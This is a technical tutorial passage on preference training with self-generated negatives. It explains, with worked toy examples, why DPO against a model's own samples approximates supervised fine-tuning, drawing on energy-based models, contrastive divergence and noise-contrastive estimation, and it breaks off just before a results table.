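# Preference training with self-generated negatives: when it amounts to imitation

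## Demonstrations, preference pairs and how a model is trained on each

Preference training with self-generated negatives is a way of fine-tuning a language model, which means adjusting a model already trained on a large body of text so that it answers prompts in a desired way. Each training item consists of a prompt and two responses. One is a demonstration, which is an answer that a person or another model supplied as an example to copy. The model being trained generates the other. Training raises the probability of the demonstration relative to the model's own answer.

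The loss comes from preference learning, where someone has usually compared two answers and picked the better one. Here nobody makes that comparison, and the demonstration is automatically treated as the better answer, so it is unclear whether the method teaches a model what people prefer or only to copy. An identity from the older literature on energy-based models (models that turn scores into probabilities) shows that, under certain conditions, the average update equals the one from ordinary training on the demonstrations alone. Researchers disagree about how fully this identity answers the question. Following the disagreement requires some familiarity with two standard methods: supervised fine-tuning, which uses demonstrations, and Direct Preference Optimization, which uses preference pairs.

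### A model as a distribution over responses

For a given prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. It builds a response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

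Sampling from the model means drawing a response according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers. The model computes an unbounded number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Because the probabilities must add to one, raising only one token's logit lowers the probability of every other token.

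Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, each with its own logit. The model gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), while the demonstrator (the source of the demonstrations) gives them (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The model produces A too often, C too rarely and B at the right rate.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the log-probability of demonstrations. Its loss is

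L_SFT = −E[ log π(y | x) ],

where the average E runs over prompts and their demonstrations. Minimising this loss is maximum likelihood, the statistician's standard recipe of choosing the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, the objective is the same guess-the-next-token objective that developers use in pretraining, and only the data differ. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on post-training, adds one practical detail: developers usually leave the prompt out of the loss, so that the model learns how to respond and not how to ask.

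People write some demonstrations. Jurafsky and Martin cite the Aya corpus, for which 3,000 fluent speakers of 65 languages wrote 204,000 prompts and responses. But Lambert describes completions written by other models as the dominant approach now, with human data still needed for unusual tasks such as specialist work in healthcare or law. Imitating demonstrations therefore often means imitating a stronger model.

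What does one SFT step do to the logits? Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, write the loss in terms of a target that puts probability one on the demonstrated token and zero on every other. The gradient on each logit is then the model's probability minus the target's. Training moves against the gradient, so the push on each logit is target minus model. Applied to whole responses in the toy case, a demonstration of C gives

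(0, 0, 1) − (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) = (−0.5, −0.3, +0.8).

The logit of C, the demonstrated token, goes up, while the logits of A and B each go down by the probability the model currently gives that token. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same calculation as a flow in which every other token's logit falls by that token's probability and the demonstrated token's logit rises by the total.

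The demonstrator does not always give C, of course. It gives A in two cases out of ten, B in three and C in five. Averaging the three possible pushes with those weights gives

(0.2, 0.3, 0.5) − (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) = (−0.3, 0, +0.3).

This is the demonstrator's distribution minus the model's. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives the general form for any softmax model that learns from a data distribution. Besides raising the probability of good answers, SFT lowers the probability of any answer the model gives more often than the demonstrator does. It does this without rejected responses, so nobody has to label A as bad.

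A full step of that size changes the probabilities to roughly (0.39, 0.32, 0.29). B's share rises slightly although its logit did not move, because A lost more than C gained. The next average push is smaller, about (−0.19, −0.02, +0.21), and the average push reaches zero when the two distributions match. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, state the general result that the SFT loss reaches its minimum when the model's distribution matches that of the demonstrations. In a real network, all logits depend on shared parameters, so a step on one prompt also changes the answers to others. Huang and colleagues represent this effect with a matrix that multiplies the same difference between demonstrator and model as in the toy case.

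A model that matches the demonstrator's distribution may not give the best answer. If C is the best response in the toy case, a perfectly trained imitator still gives A a fifth of the time, because the demonstrator does. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception without asserting it in half of its answers.

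### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Preference data show which of a model's possible outputs are wanted. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Jurafsky and Martin point out that preferences are easier for people to provide than demonstrations, because a judge needs only an opinion about a response, not the skill to produce it.

To learn from pairs, one needs an assumption about how judgments arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952 and which has the same form as the Elo ratings of chess players. It gives each response a score r, the reward, and sets the probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 at

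P(1 beats 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic sigmoid, σ, maps any number to a value between zero and one. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73 and a lead of three points about 0.95. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every response's score does not change the probabilities. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation, which seems right because it cannot represent, for instance, a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

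Classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores in two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model by minimising −log σ(r of chosen − r of rejected) over many pairs. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-reward responses, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

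### The DPO loss and its gradient

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the closed-form solution of the RLHF objective and rearranged it, so that the language model's own probabilities express the reward. The resulting implicit reward of a response is

r̂(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ],

where π is the model in training and π_ref the reference model. A response has a positive implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference, and a negative one if training has made it less probable. (The rearrangement also produces a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another.) Putting the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss

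L_DPO = −E[ log σ( r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected) ) ],

and its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

−β E[ σ( r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen) ) × ( ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) ) ].

The second bracket gives the direction. A training step moves against the gradient, so the first term in the bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen response, exactly as SFT on that response would. The second lowers the log-probability of the rejected one. In the toy case, take C as chosen and A as rejected. The first term contributes (−0.5, −0.3, +0.8) and the second subtracts (+0.5, −0.3, −0.2), which leaves

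(−1, 0, +1).

Training on the pair pushes down only A and leaves B out, whereas SFT on C alone pushes down both A and B according to their probabilities.

The sigmoid in front is a weight between zero and one. In *Lecture 6* of the same course, Lambert describes it as "how wrong" the model is. It approaches one when the implicit reward ranks the rejected response far above the chosen one. It approaches zero when the ranking is right by a wide margin, so such pairs contribute almost nothing. At the start of training from the reference model, every implicit reward is zero, so the weight is one half for every pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

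The constant β appears twice. Outside the average it scales the whole step, so a larger β makes the step larger, but inside the sigmoid a larger β makes the weight fade faster. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. With β = 1 the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, while with β = 0.1 it is still about 0.47. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to the reference. Jurafsky and Martin give 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range, so the weight stays close to one half for modest changes in probability. In long responses, however, small changes on hundreds of tokens multiply into a large change for the whole response, which can move the weight far from one half.

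The loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so training can reduce it while the chosen response becomes less probable, if the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. Lambert reports that this sometimes happens in real runs.

DPO made preference training much easier for groups without the engineering to run reinforcement learning, and it is still used. Lambert lists Olmo 3, an open model from November 2025, among those trained with DPO, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, from December 2025, among those trained with a mixture that includes it. Lambert thinks DPO is a way to get a solid model but not the best one.

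### Where the pairs come from

The DPO loss does not specify who produced the two responses or who chose between them. In the original recipe, the reference model generates both and a person picks the better one. Jurafsky and Martin describe a more efficient variant used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Annotators ranked four sampled outputs at a time, so each ranking yielded six pairs. The judge can also be a model, as in the UltraFeedback dataset, where GPT-4 ranked outputs from a varied set of language models.

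All of these pairs carry a judged label, meaning a preference that a person, model or checker gave after comparing or testing the responses. Lambert's teaching example is a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and says that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says vaguely that light interacts with the atmosphere and that it is basically physics. An annotator reads both and picks the first. A judged label depends on what the two responses say, though it can be mistaken. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that GPT-4 and similar judges have a known bias towards longer answers and towards answers that resemble their own.

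Chen and colleagues' method, Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN), instead takes a demonstration from an SFT dataset as the chosen response and a sample from the model itself as the rejected one. One pair concerns the most popular form of transport for commuters in Southampton. The demonstration includes a disclaimer about lacking access to current data and then names buses. The model's answer states that 55% of commuters use cars and 23% public transport. The demonstration would have been the chosen response even if the model's figures had been accurate. This is a source label, meaning a preference fixed in advance by where a response came from, without anyone judging its quality. The label may well be right on average, if the demonstrator is usually better than the model, but in any single pair it records only which response came from the dataset.

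Both responses in a pair can also come from models other than the one being trained. For Olmo 3, the developers took chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected responses from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The label again comes from the source, because the larger model is presumed to answer better. UltraFeedback also uses responses from other models, but does not label them by source.

The kind of label affects what a model can learn from a pair. A judge who compares two responses adds an opinion that neither response contains. With a source label, the only evidence about what people want is the demonstration, which was already available for SFT. Including the model's own sample may still change the update, so that it pushes harder on some responses than on others, but the sample adds no evidence about what people want.

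Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, study a setup where the chosen responses are fixed before training and each rejected response is sampled from the current model. In the toy case, the model samples A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. SFT already pushes the three responses down in these same proportions, which raises the question of what the preference pair adds to the demonstration.

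## How energy-based models use their own samples as negatives

SFT pushes each response down in proportion to how often the model samples it. In the 1980s, researchers working on energy-based models could not calculate this downward push, so they had the model generate samples and used those as negatives.

An energy-based model gives every item x a number E(x), its energy, and turns energies into probabilities with

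p(x) = e^(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ e^(−E(x′)).

The sum runs over all possible items x′, and low energy means high probability. Z is the normalising constant, which makes the probabilities add to one. The toy case takes this form if e^(−E) is 5 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. Then Z is 10 and the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as before. The energy is the logit with its sign reversed.

Almost any network that maps an item to a number can serve as the energy. Xu (2022), in *Self-Adapting Noise-Contrastive Estimation for Energy-Based Models*, gives this flexibility as the main advantage of such models. The drawback is that Z has a term for every possible item. Three terms are easy to add, but a picture of 16 by 16 black or white pixels has 2^256 possible states, about 10^77, which is too many to sum. We can still calculate how much more probable one picture is than another, because Z cancels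 from the ratio, but we can't calculate the probability of either picture.

### The likelihood gradient

Maximum likelihood needs the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the model's parameters. Taking the logarithm of the definition splits it into two parts:

log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z.

The first part concerns only the item x. The second concerns every item, because Z contains all their energies. Its gradient is

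∇ log Z = (1/Z) Σ ∇e^(−E(x′)) = −Σ [e^(−E(x′)) / Z] ∇E(x′) = −Σ p(x′) ∇E(x′).

Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of −∇E(x′), and the bracket that remains is the model's own probability of x′. The intractable sum has become an average over the model's samples, which one can estimate by drawing some. Averaged over the data, the gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

E_model[∇E] − E_data[∇E].

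A training step up this gradient lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of the model's own samples. The samples enter only through the normalising constant, and nobody has judged them to be bad. Without them, training could keep lowering the energy of the data indefinitely while the energy of everything else fell too. The combined update raises an item's energy if the model produces it more often than it appears in the data.

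In the toy case, with a separate energy for each response, the gradient on the energies is

(0.5, 0.3, 0.2) − (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) = (+0.3, 0, −0.3).

Reversing the sign gives the average SFT push on the logits, (−0.3, 0, +0.3). The two agree because a softmax is an energy-based model with few enough items that a computer can sum Z directly.

### The two phases of a Boltzmann machine

Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985) built a learning rule from this gradient in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*. A Boltzmann machine is a network of units, each on or off, with a weight on each connection. Its energy is −Σ w_ij s_i s_j, where s_i is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if off, so a positive weight favours states in which both units are on. The visible units hold the data, and the hidden units are free to represent regularities in the data. Each unit switches on or off at random, with a probability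 that depends on the energy difference between its two states. After enough time, the network reaches thermal equilibrium, where the frequency of each state follows the energy formula.

The derivative of this energy with respect to w_ij is −s_i s_j, so the likelihood gradient reduces to a difference between two frequencies:

change in w_ij = ε (p_ij − p′_ij),

where ε sets the step size. The first frequency, p_ij, is how often units i and j are on together while a training example holds the visible units fixed. Ackley and colleagues called this clamping. The second, p′_ij, is how often the two units are on together when the network runs freely and produces patterns of its own. The clamped phase strengthens links between units that are on together in the data, and the free-running phase weakens links between units that are on together in the model's samples. Ackley and colleagues derived the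 rule by minimising a measure of the distance between the network's distribution and the environment's, and noted that this is equivalent to maximum likelihood. All the evidence about the environment enters in the clamped phase.

Their encoder experiments show what the free-running phase does. Two groups of four visible units had to agree on which one of the four was on, and they could communicate only through two hidden units. Two binary units have four states, so a solution needs a different hidden code for each visible unit in a group. Partway through training, two visible units in a group often shared a code. They were never meant to be on together in the data, but they often were when the network ran freely. This higher frequency in the free-running phase lowered the weight between them, and they came to inhibit each other. The codes of competing units also tended to become more different.

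The network found a solution in all 250 tests, after a median of 110 learning cycles. A network with eight units in each group and three hidden units found all eight codes in only 16 of 20 runs of 4,000 cycles. Ackley and colleagues described the algorithm as very slow, and much of the time went to letting the network settle before each measurement.

### Contrastive divergence

Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, identified a second difficulty besides the time to reach equilibrium. Samples from the model's full distribution vary a great deal, which can swamp the gradient. Even when the average gradient is zero, the parameters can drift away from regions where the samples vary most. Hinton compared this to sand on a vibrating sheet of tin, which collects where the sheet is still even though the average push is zero everywhere.

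The remedy was to start sampling at a training example and stop almost immediately. In a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has links only between visible and hidden units, one sets the visible units to the example, samples the hidden units from them, and then samples the visible units from the hidden ones. The result, called a reconstruction, is a slightly distorted copy of the example and serves as the negative. Because each reconstruction resembles its own example, much of the variation cancels when one subtracts the negative's contribution from the example's, as it does with matched pairs in a clinical trial.

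A reconstruction is not a sample from the model's distribution, so this procedure no longer follows the likelihood gradient. Hinton worked out what it follows instead. Write KL for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Maximum likelihood minimises KL(data, model). Contrastive divergence is

KL(data, model) − KL(reconstructions, model).

One step of sampling brings the distribution closer to the model's, so this difference cannot be negative. If the sampler can reach every state, the difference is zero only when the model is perfect. Its gradient contains the difference between data and reconstructions, plus a second term that arises because changing the parameters also changes the reconstructions. The second term is hard to compute, and Hinton left it out.

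To check whether that was safe, Hinton computed the exact quantities in networks small enough to allow it. In 100,000 networks with eight visible and four hidden units and random weights, a single update was almost certain to improve the contrastive divergence. Hinton also measured the log-likelihood in 1,000 such networks, and it fell in only two. Updates from short chains thus approximate a different objective from maximum likelihood, but they nearly always raise the likelihood too. The tests covered only single updates to tiny networks, so the result is reassuring but does not guarantee the same for long training runs of large models.

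Short chains can also miss regions far from any training example to which the model may give high probability, because a chain that starts at the data and takes one step will not reach them. Hinton thought such regions unlikely if the energy varies smoothly, and suggested long runs without any data to find and remove them.

Hinton also warns against reading the update as maximising the average log-probability of the data minus that of the reconstructions. A model can bring that difference to its maximum of zero by making every possible item equally probable, which is useless. Xu describes a similar failure in practice, where models trained with chains that start at the data tend to end up with the same energy everywhere. An update built from data and negatives can be sound even if the most obvious objective for it is flawed.

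### Noise-contrastive estimation

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, took a different way round the normalising constant. They drew the negatives from a noise distribution q that they chose in advance and whose probabilities they could calculate. The task is then to tell data from noise. With equal numbers of each, a model p implies that an item came from the data with probability

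h(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)) = σ( log p(x) − log q(x) ),

where σ is the same sigmoid as in the Bradley-Terry model. Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) adjusts p to maximise

V = E_data[ log h(x) ] + E_noise[ log(1 − h(x)) ].

This is ordinary logistic regression with two classes. It can recover a whole distribution because a perfect classifier gives the density ratio, which is an item's probability in the data divided by its probability in the noise. Suppose the noise in the toy case produces A, B and C with probability one third each. The demonstrator's probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the ratios are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5, and the best possible classifier gives A a probability of 0.375 of being data, B about 0.47 and C 0.6. Anyone who knows the noise distribution can calculate the demonstrator's distribution from these figures. The noise must cover everything in the data, because if it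 never produced C, the classifier would learn only that C is always data.

NCE treats Z as one more parameter to learn. The model becomes log p(x) = −E(x) + c, where c should end up equal to −log Z. As Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) point out in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, maximum likelihood could not learn c, because raising c would raise the apparent probability of all the data without limit. NCE avoids this because too large a c makes the classifier mistake noise for data, which the second half of the objective penalises.

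Gutmann and Hyvärinen also calculated how much accuracy is lost, for large datasets, by estimating a model through contrast with noise instead of by maximum likelihood. If the model is already normalised, the estimates become as accurate as those of maximum likelihood when the number of noise samples per data point grows without limit, whichever suitable noise one uses. If the noise distribution equals the data distribution, one noise sample per data point gives twice the error variance of maximum likelihood, and ten give 1.1 times. For large datasets, then, contrast with noise does not make a normalised model more accurate than maximum likelihood does, and makes it less accurate when the noise samples are few.

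### Goodfellow's proof

Very crude noise makes the classification too easy, so the model learns little about the data. Gutmann and Hyvärinen suggested fitting a preliminary model first and using that as the noise. Goodfellow (2014), in *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models*, took the idea further by copying the model after every training step and using the copy as the noise for the next step. This method is called self-contrastive estimation, and Goodfellow proved that its expected gradient is half that of maximum likelihood.

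The proof takes a few lines. Write p for the model in training and q for the copy. The objective is

V = E_data[ log p − log(p + q) ] + E_q[ log q − log(p + q) ].

The gradient acts on p and leaves q alone, so log q drops out. That leaves log p and two appearances of log(p + q), whose gradient is

∇ log(p + q) = ∇p / (p + q) = [ p / (p + q) ] ∇ log p.

The last step uses the fact that ∇p equals p ∇ log p, which requires every probability to be above zero. Only now, with the differentiation done, may one use the fact that p and q are equal. The bracket becomes one half. The data part of the gradient is then

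E_data[ ∇ log p − ½ ∇ log p ] = ½ E_data[ ∇ log p ],

and the noise part is

−½ E_q[ ∇ log p ] = −½ Σ p ∇ log p = −½ Σ ∇p = −½ ∇ Σ p = −½ ∇ 1 = 0.

The noise part vanishes because probabilities always add to one. A parameter change that makes some of the model's samples more probable must make others less probable, and these changes cancel when each sample is weighted by how often the model draws it. The remaining gradient is half the maximum likelihood gradient, and doubling the learning rate makes up for the factor of one half.

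The gradient has to be taken before p and q are set equal. If the classifier were first simplified to h = ½, the objective would be log ½ + log ½ = −2 log 2 for every setting of the parameters. Its gradient would then be zero, and training would have no effect. The noise therefore has to be a separate copy with frozen parameters, so that a change in the model creates a difference between model and noise that the classifier can use. This difference is zero at the moment of copying, but its derivative with respect to the model's parameters is not.

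This also explains why the value of the objective never improves from one copy to the next. In the toy case it starts at −2 log 2, about −1.386. A step that moves the model from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to about (0.39, 0.32, 0.29), with the noise still at the old values, raises it to about −1.31. Then the noise becomes a copy of the new model, and the objective drops back to −1.386. As Goodfellow describes it, maximum likelihood climbs a single objective, while self-contrastive estimation builds a new one at each step. The new objective always has the same value at the current parameters, and its slope there is half that of the log-likelihood. The model can therefore improve steadily while the training curve stays flat, so one has to measure progress another way, such as by the probability of held-out data.

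Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood*, derived a more general expression that shows where the half comes from. If one gives the noise M times the weight of the data, the NCE gradient is

Σ w(x) [ p_data(x) − p(x) ] ∇ log p(x), where w(x) = M q(x) / (M q(x) + p(x)).

Maximum likelihood has the same form with w equal to one everywhere. Using a fresh copy of the model as noise with M = 1 makes w one half everywhere, which is Goodfellow's result. A very large M makes w approach one even if the noise never changes, though with limited samples the estimate may become much more variable. For an ordinary fixed noise distribution and a moderate M, w differs from item to item, so training corrects some of the model's errors faster than others.

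### When the negatives are necessary

Xu arrived at the same method for energy-based models, with a frozen copy as the noise, and also found half the likelihood gradient. But in Xu's version the noise part does not vanish. The gradient to climb is

½ ( E_model[∇E] − E_data[∇E] ),

and the model's samples make up the first term. Xu needed 100 steps of approximate sampling to produce each one, and found in experiments on images that updating the copy more often gave better pictures.

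Both results are correct, and they differ only in the quantity being differentiated. For an energy-based model, ∇ log p(x) = −∇E(x) − ∇ log Z. Goodfellow's calculation uses both terms, which cancel on average over the model's own samples. When only the energy can be computed, ∇ log Z is missing, and the negatives supply it. An unnormalised model therefore needs negatives, or some substitute for them, to do maximum likelihood, whereas the gradient of a normalised model's log-probability already includes ∇ log Z.

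A standard language model is normalised. At each position, the softmax makes the probabilities of the next token add to one, and *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) notes that this local normalisation carries over to the whole sequence. To see why, add up the probabilities of all responses that differ only in their last token. The last factor sums to one and disappears. The same then happens to the token before it, and so on back to the start. (The responses must also end at some point, which a length limit ensures.)

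With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens. A model that gave each whole sequence a single energy would have to sum over all of them, while a language model sums over 50,000 tokens at each of the 20 positions, or a million terms in total. Even that once took so much compute that researchers trained language models with NCE. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a language model gives up the single global energy to avoid the larger sum, and that its training is exact maximum likelihood.

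For such a model the step that removed the noise term in Goodfellow's proof becomes a general identity. For any prompt x,

E[ ∇ log π(y | x) ] = 0 when y is a sample from π itself.

In the toy case, the model samples responses A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Raising the log-probability of A pushes the three logits by (+0.5, −0.3, −0.2), raising that of B pushes them by (−0.5, +0.7, −0.2), and raising that of C pushes them by (−0.5, −0.3, +0.8). Weighted by how often the model samples each response, these pushes add up to (0, 0, 0). Lowering the log-probability of the model's own samples therefore leaves the logits unchanged on average.

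An unnormalised version of the same model would behave differently, because raising a response's score pushes up that response alone. Training on the data alone would therefore push every score up, by an average of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The same average over the model's own samples is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and subtracting it gives the correct update, (−0.3, 0, +0.3). But the samples' average equals the model's probabilities, which the softmax in the normalised model has already computed and SFT subtracts exactly. Sampling negatives would estimate the same numbers with error. A single sample gives an estimate of either one or zero for A's share, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around the true value, and reducing that to 0.05 takes 100 samples.

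In real responses, SFT and sampled negatives lower probabilities at different points. SFT lowers the probability of the alternatives to each demonstrated token, after prefixes that occur in the demonstration. A response sampled from the model soon diverges from the demonstration and reaches prefixes that occur in no demonstration, where SFT gives no training signal. Under the identity, sampled negatives don't correct the model there on average. The model draws each next token in proportion to its probability given the prefix, so the changes to that probability cancel as they do in the toy case. A single sample still changes the model at those points, but in a random direction.

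Sampled negatives could in principle influence where a language model's parameters settle even while their average push is zero, because Hinton's observation about the sheet of tin applies to any training noise whose size depends on the parameters. The cancellation holds only for samples from the current model. If they come from an older copy, or from a sampling procedure that favours the most likely tokens, the frequency of each response no longer matches its probability under the current model, and the average push need not be zero.

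## The view that preference training against own samples is imitation

Lowering the log-probability of a language model's own samples leaves the model unchanged on average if all the samples have equal weight. DPO lowers the log-probability of the rejected response in each pair. If the model wrote those responses and every pair had equal weight, they would have no effect on average, and training would amount to imitating the chosen responses. But DPO gives each pair its own weight, so whether the training is imitation depends on how much the weights differ.

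### When model and reference coincide

Suppose the reference model is a copy of the model in training, renewed before every step, and each rejected response is a fresh sample. The implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), is then zero for every response, and every pair has weight σ(0) = ½. The expected DPO step moves the parameters along

(β/2) ( E_demo[∇ log π(y)] − E_model[∇ log π(y)] ) = (β/2) E_demo[∇ log π(y)].

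The second average is zero, so the expected update is exactly β/2 times the SFT update. This is the DPO version of Goodfellow's result for self-contrastive estimation, and both results require the copy to stay frozen during the gradient calculation.

The result holds for any β and for any demonstrator, good or bad. The chosen and rejected responses need not be independent, as long as the rejected ones, taken on their own, follow the model's distribution. If the reference never changes, the result still holds for the first step of a run.

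In the toy case, the demonstrator gives A, B and C with probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and the model gives them with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Nine kinds of pair can occur, with these frequencies:

| | Rejected A | Rejected B | Rejected C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen A | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Chosen B | 15% | 9% | 6% |
| Chosen C | 25% | 15% | 10% |

If we leave out the factor β/2, each pair pushes the chosen response's logit up by one and the rejected response's logit down by one, and a pair of identical responses has no effect. A is chosen over a different response in 10% of pairs and rejected in favor of one in 40%, so the average push on its logit is −0.3. B is chosen in 21% and rejected in 21%, for an average of 0, and C is chosen in 40% and rejected in 10%, for an average of +0.3. The average push on the three logits is therefore (−0.3, 0, +0.3), the same as for SFT.

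Individual updates are noisier with preference pairs than with SFT, however. The push on A's logit has a standard deviation of 0.40 with one demonstration and 0.64 with one pair. Estimating the average push of −0.3 with a standard error of 0.03 therefore takes about 180 demonstrations or about 460 pairs. The variance summed over the three logits doubles from 0.62 to 1.24. Sampling several rejected responses per demonstration reduces the variance towards SFT's, but not below it.

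### When the reference stays fixed

Most DPO runs keep one reference throughout, so the weights drift away from one half as the model changes. Pan and colleagues proved a theorem for this case, with chosen responses from a fixed distribution and rejected responses from the current model. They replace the sigmoid with its straight-line approximation near zero,

σ(z) ≈ ½ + z/4.

Write g_c and g_r for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and r̂_c and r̂_r for their implicit rewards. The gradient of the DPO loss becomes

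−β E[ ( ½ + ¼(r̂_r − r̂_c) ) ( g_c − g_r ) ].

The constant ½ gives −(β/2) E[g_c], which is the SFT gradient times β/2, because the average of g_r is zero. Now take the part where the rewards multiply g_r. If the two responses are independent, E[r̂_c g_r] splits into a product that contains the average of g_r, so it vanishes. What remains is

(β/4) E[ r̂_r g_r ] = (β²/4) E_model[ log(π/π_ref) ∇ log π ] = (β²/4) ∇KL(model‖reference).

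The last step differentiates KL(model‖reference), which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's samples. Differentiating the logarithm itself adds only another average of ∇ log π, which is again zero. Together these parts are the gradient of

(β/2) [ SFT loss + (β/2) KL(model‖reference) ].

On this account, DPO against current samples is SFT with a mild penalty for moving away from the reference model. Conversely, *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) derives SFT as a special case of implicit reward learning, in the same family as DPO, and identifies the missing KL term as the distinguishing feature of ordinary SFT.

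One part of the expansion is still missing, the one where the rewards multiply g_c:

−(β/4) E[ (r̂_r − r̂_c) g_c ].

Pan and colleagues put this into an error term, ε_β, which they add to the ½ in front of the SFT gradient. The factor depends on the response, although the notation suggests a single number. A demonstration that training has already made much more probable gets less weight than one the model has hardly learned. The omitted part is also of order β², like the KL penalty that the theorem keeps, so there is no reason to expect it to be smaller.

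In the toy case, after one full SFT-sized step, the model is at about (0.39, 0.32, 0.29), and the next SFT push would be (−0.194, −0.019, +0.213). With β = 0.1 and the reference still at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the DPO push divided by β/2 is (−0.184, −0.018, +0.202), about 5% smaller. The approximate formula gives (−0.189, −0.020, +0.208), so the KL penalty accounts for only about half of the slowdown. Here ε_β is negative on average, because training raises the implicit reward of the demonstrations more than that of the model's own samples. Pan and colleagues expect it to be positive, which would strengthen the SFT part. With β = 1, the DPO push falls to about half the SFT push. At the usual small β, the update is therefore nearly SFT, consistent with the theorem, but the theorem's formula for the remaining difference is unreliable.

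An exact decomposition makes the case for imitation without any approximation. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, split the DPO loss into a part that uses the preference labels and a part that does not. They did so for pairs in which both responses come from one distribution, but the algebra works pair by pair. If z is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, then

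−log σ(z) = −z/2 + log( e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2) ).

Swapping the two responses changes the sign of z, which changes the first term but not the second, so the labels affect the loss only through the first term. When the rejected samples come from the current model, the expected gradient of that term is exactly β/2 times the SFT gradient, however far the model has moved from the reference. The source labels therefore contribute only the SFT update. The second term is smallest at z = 0 and pulls the model back towards the reference. With β = 0.1, the toy model converges to about (0.22, 0.31, 0.47), slightly short of the demonstrator.

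### Where the approximation can fail

A small β does not guarantee a small margin, because the margin is β times a difference in log-probability ratios, and a small β lets that difference grow. When the chosen response leads by a margin of 2, the linear approximation gives a weight of zero, while the true weight is 0.12. At larger margins the approximation turns negative and would reverse the update, which the sigmoid never does. With β = 0.1, a margin of 2 requires a difference of 20 between the log-probability ratios. For two responses of 200 tokens each, that is a change of only about 5% in probability per token.

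Independence is easier to ensure. If the demonstrations already exist and the model answers each prompt without seeing them, the demonstration and the model's response are independent given the prompt. Selecting among the samples can break this independence, for instance by discarding those that resemble the demonstration or keeping the worst of several.

The sampling temperature also affects the push. Developers often sample at a temperature below one, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Pan and colleagues report using 0.6 for responses from the model in training. At that temperature, the toy model would produce A, B and C with probabilities of about (0.61, 0.26, 0.13), and the average first push would be (−0.41, +0.04, +0.37) instead of (−0.3, 0, +0.3). The additional push away from the model's most likely output comes from the sampling procedure and is unrelated to what the demonstrator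 does.

### A direct comparison with SFT

Pan and colleagues also compared the two methods in practice. They started from Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, and used 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback, both public datasets. For each prompt, a reward model picked the best of several responses. One version of the model continued SFT on these best responses. The other trained with DPO, using the same responses as chosen and its own current samples as rejected. Pan and colleagues call this online DPO, but the term often refers to a different setup, as in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), where a reward model ranks two samples from the current model. Those are judged labels, so the identity does not apply to them.

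The scores are averages over three runs:

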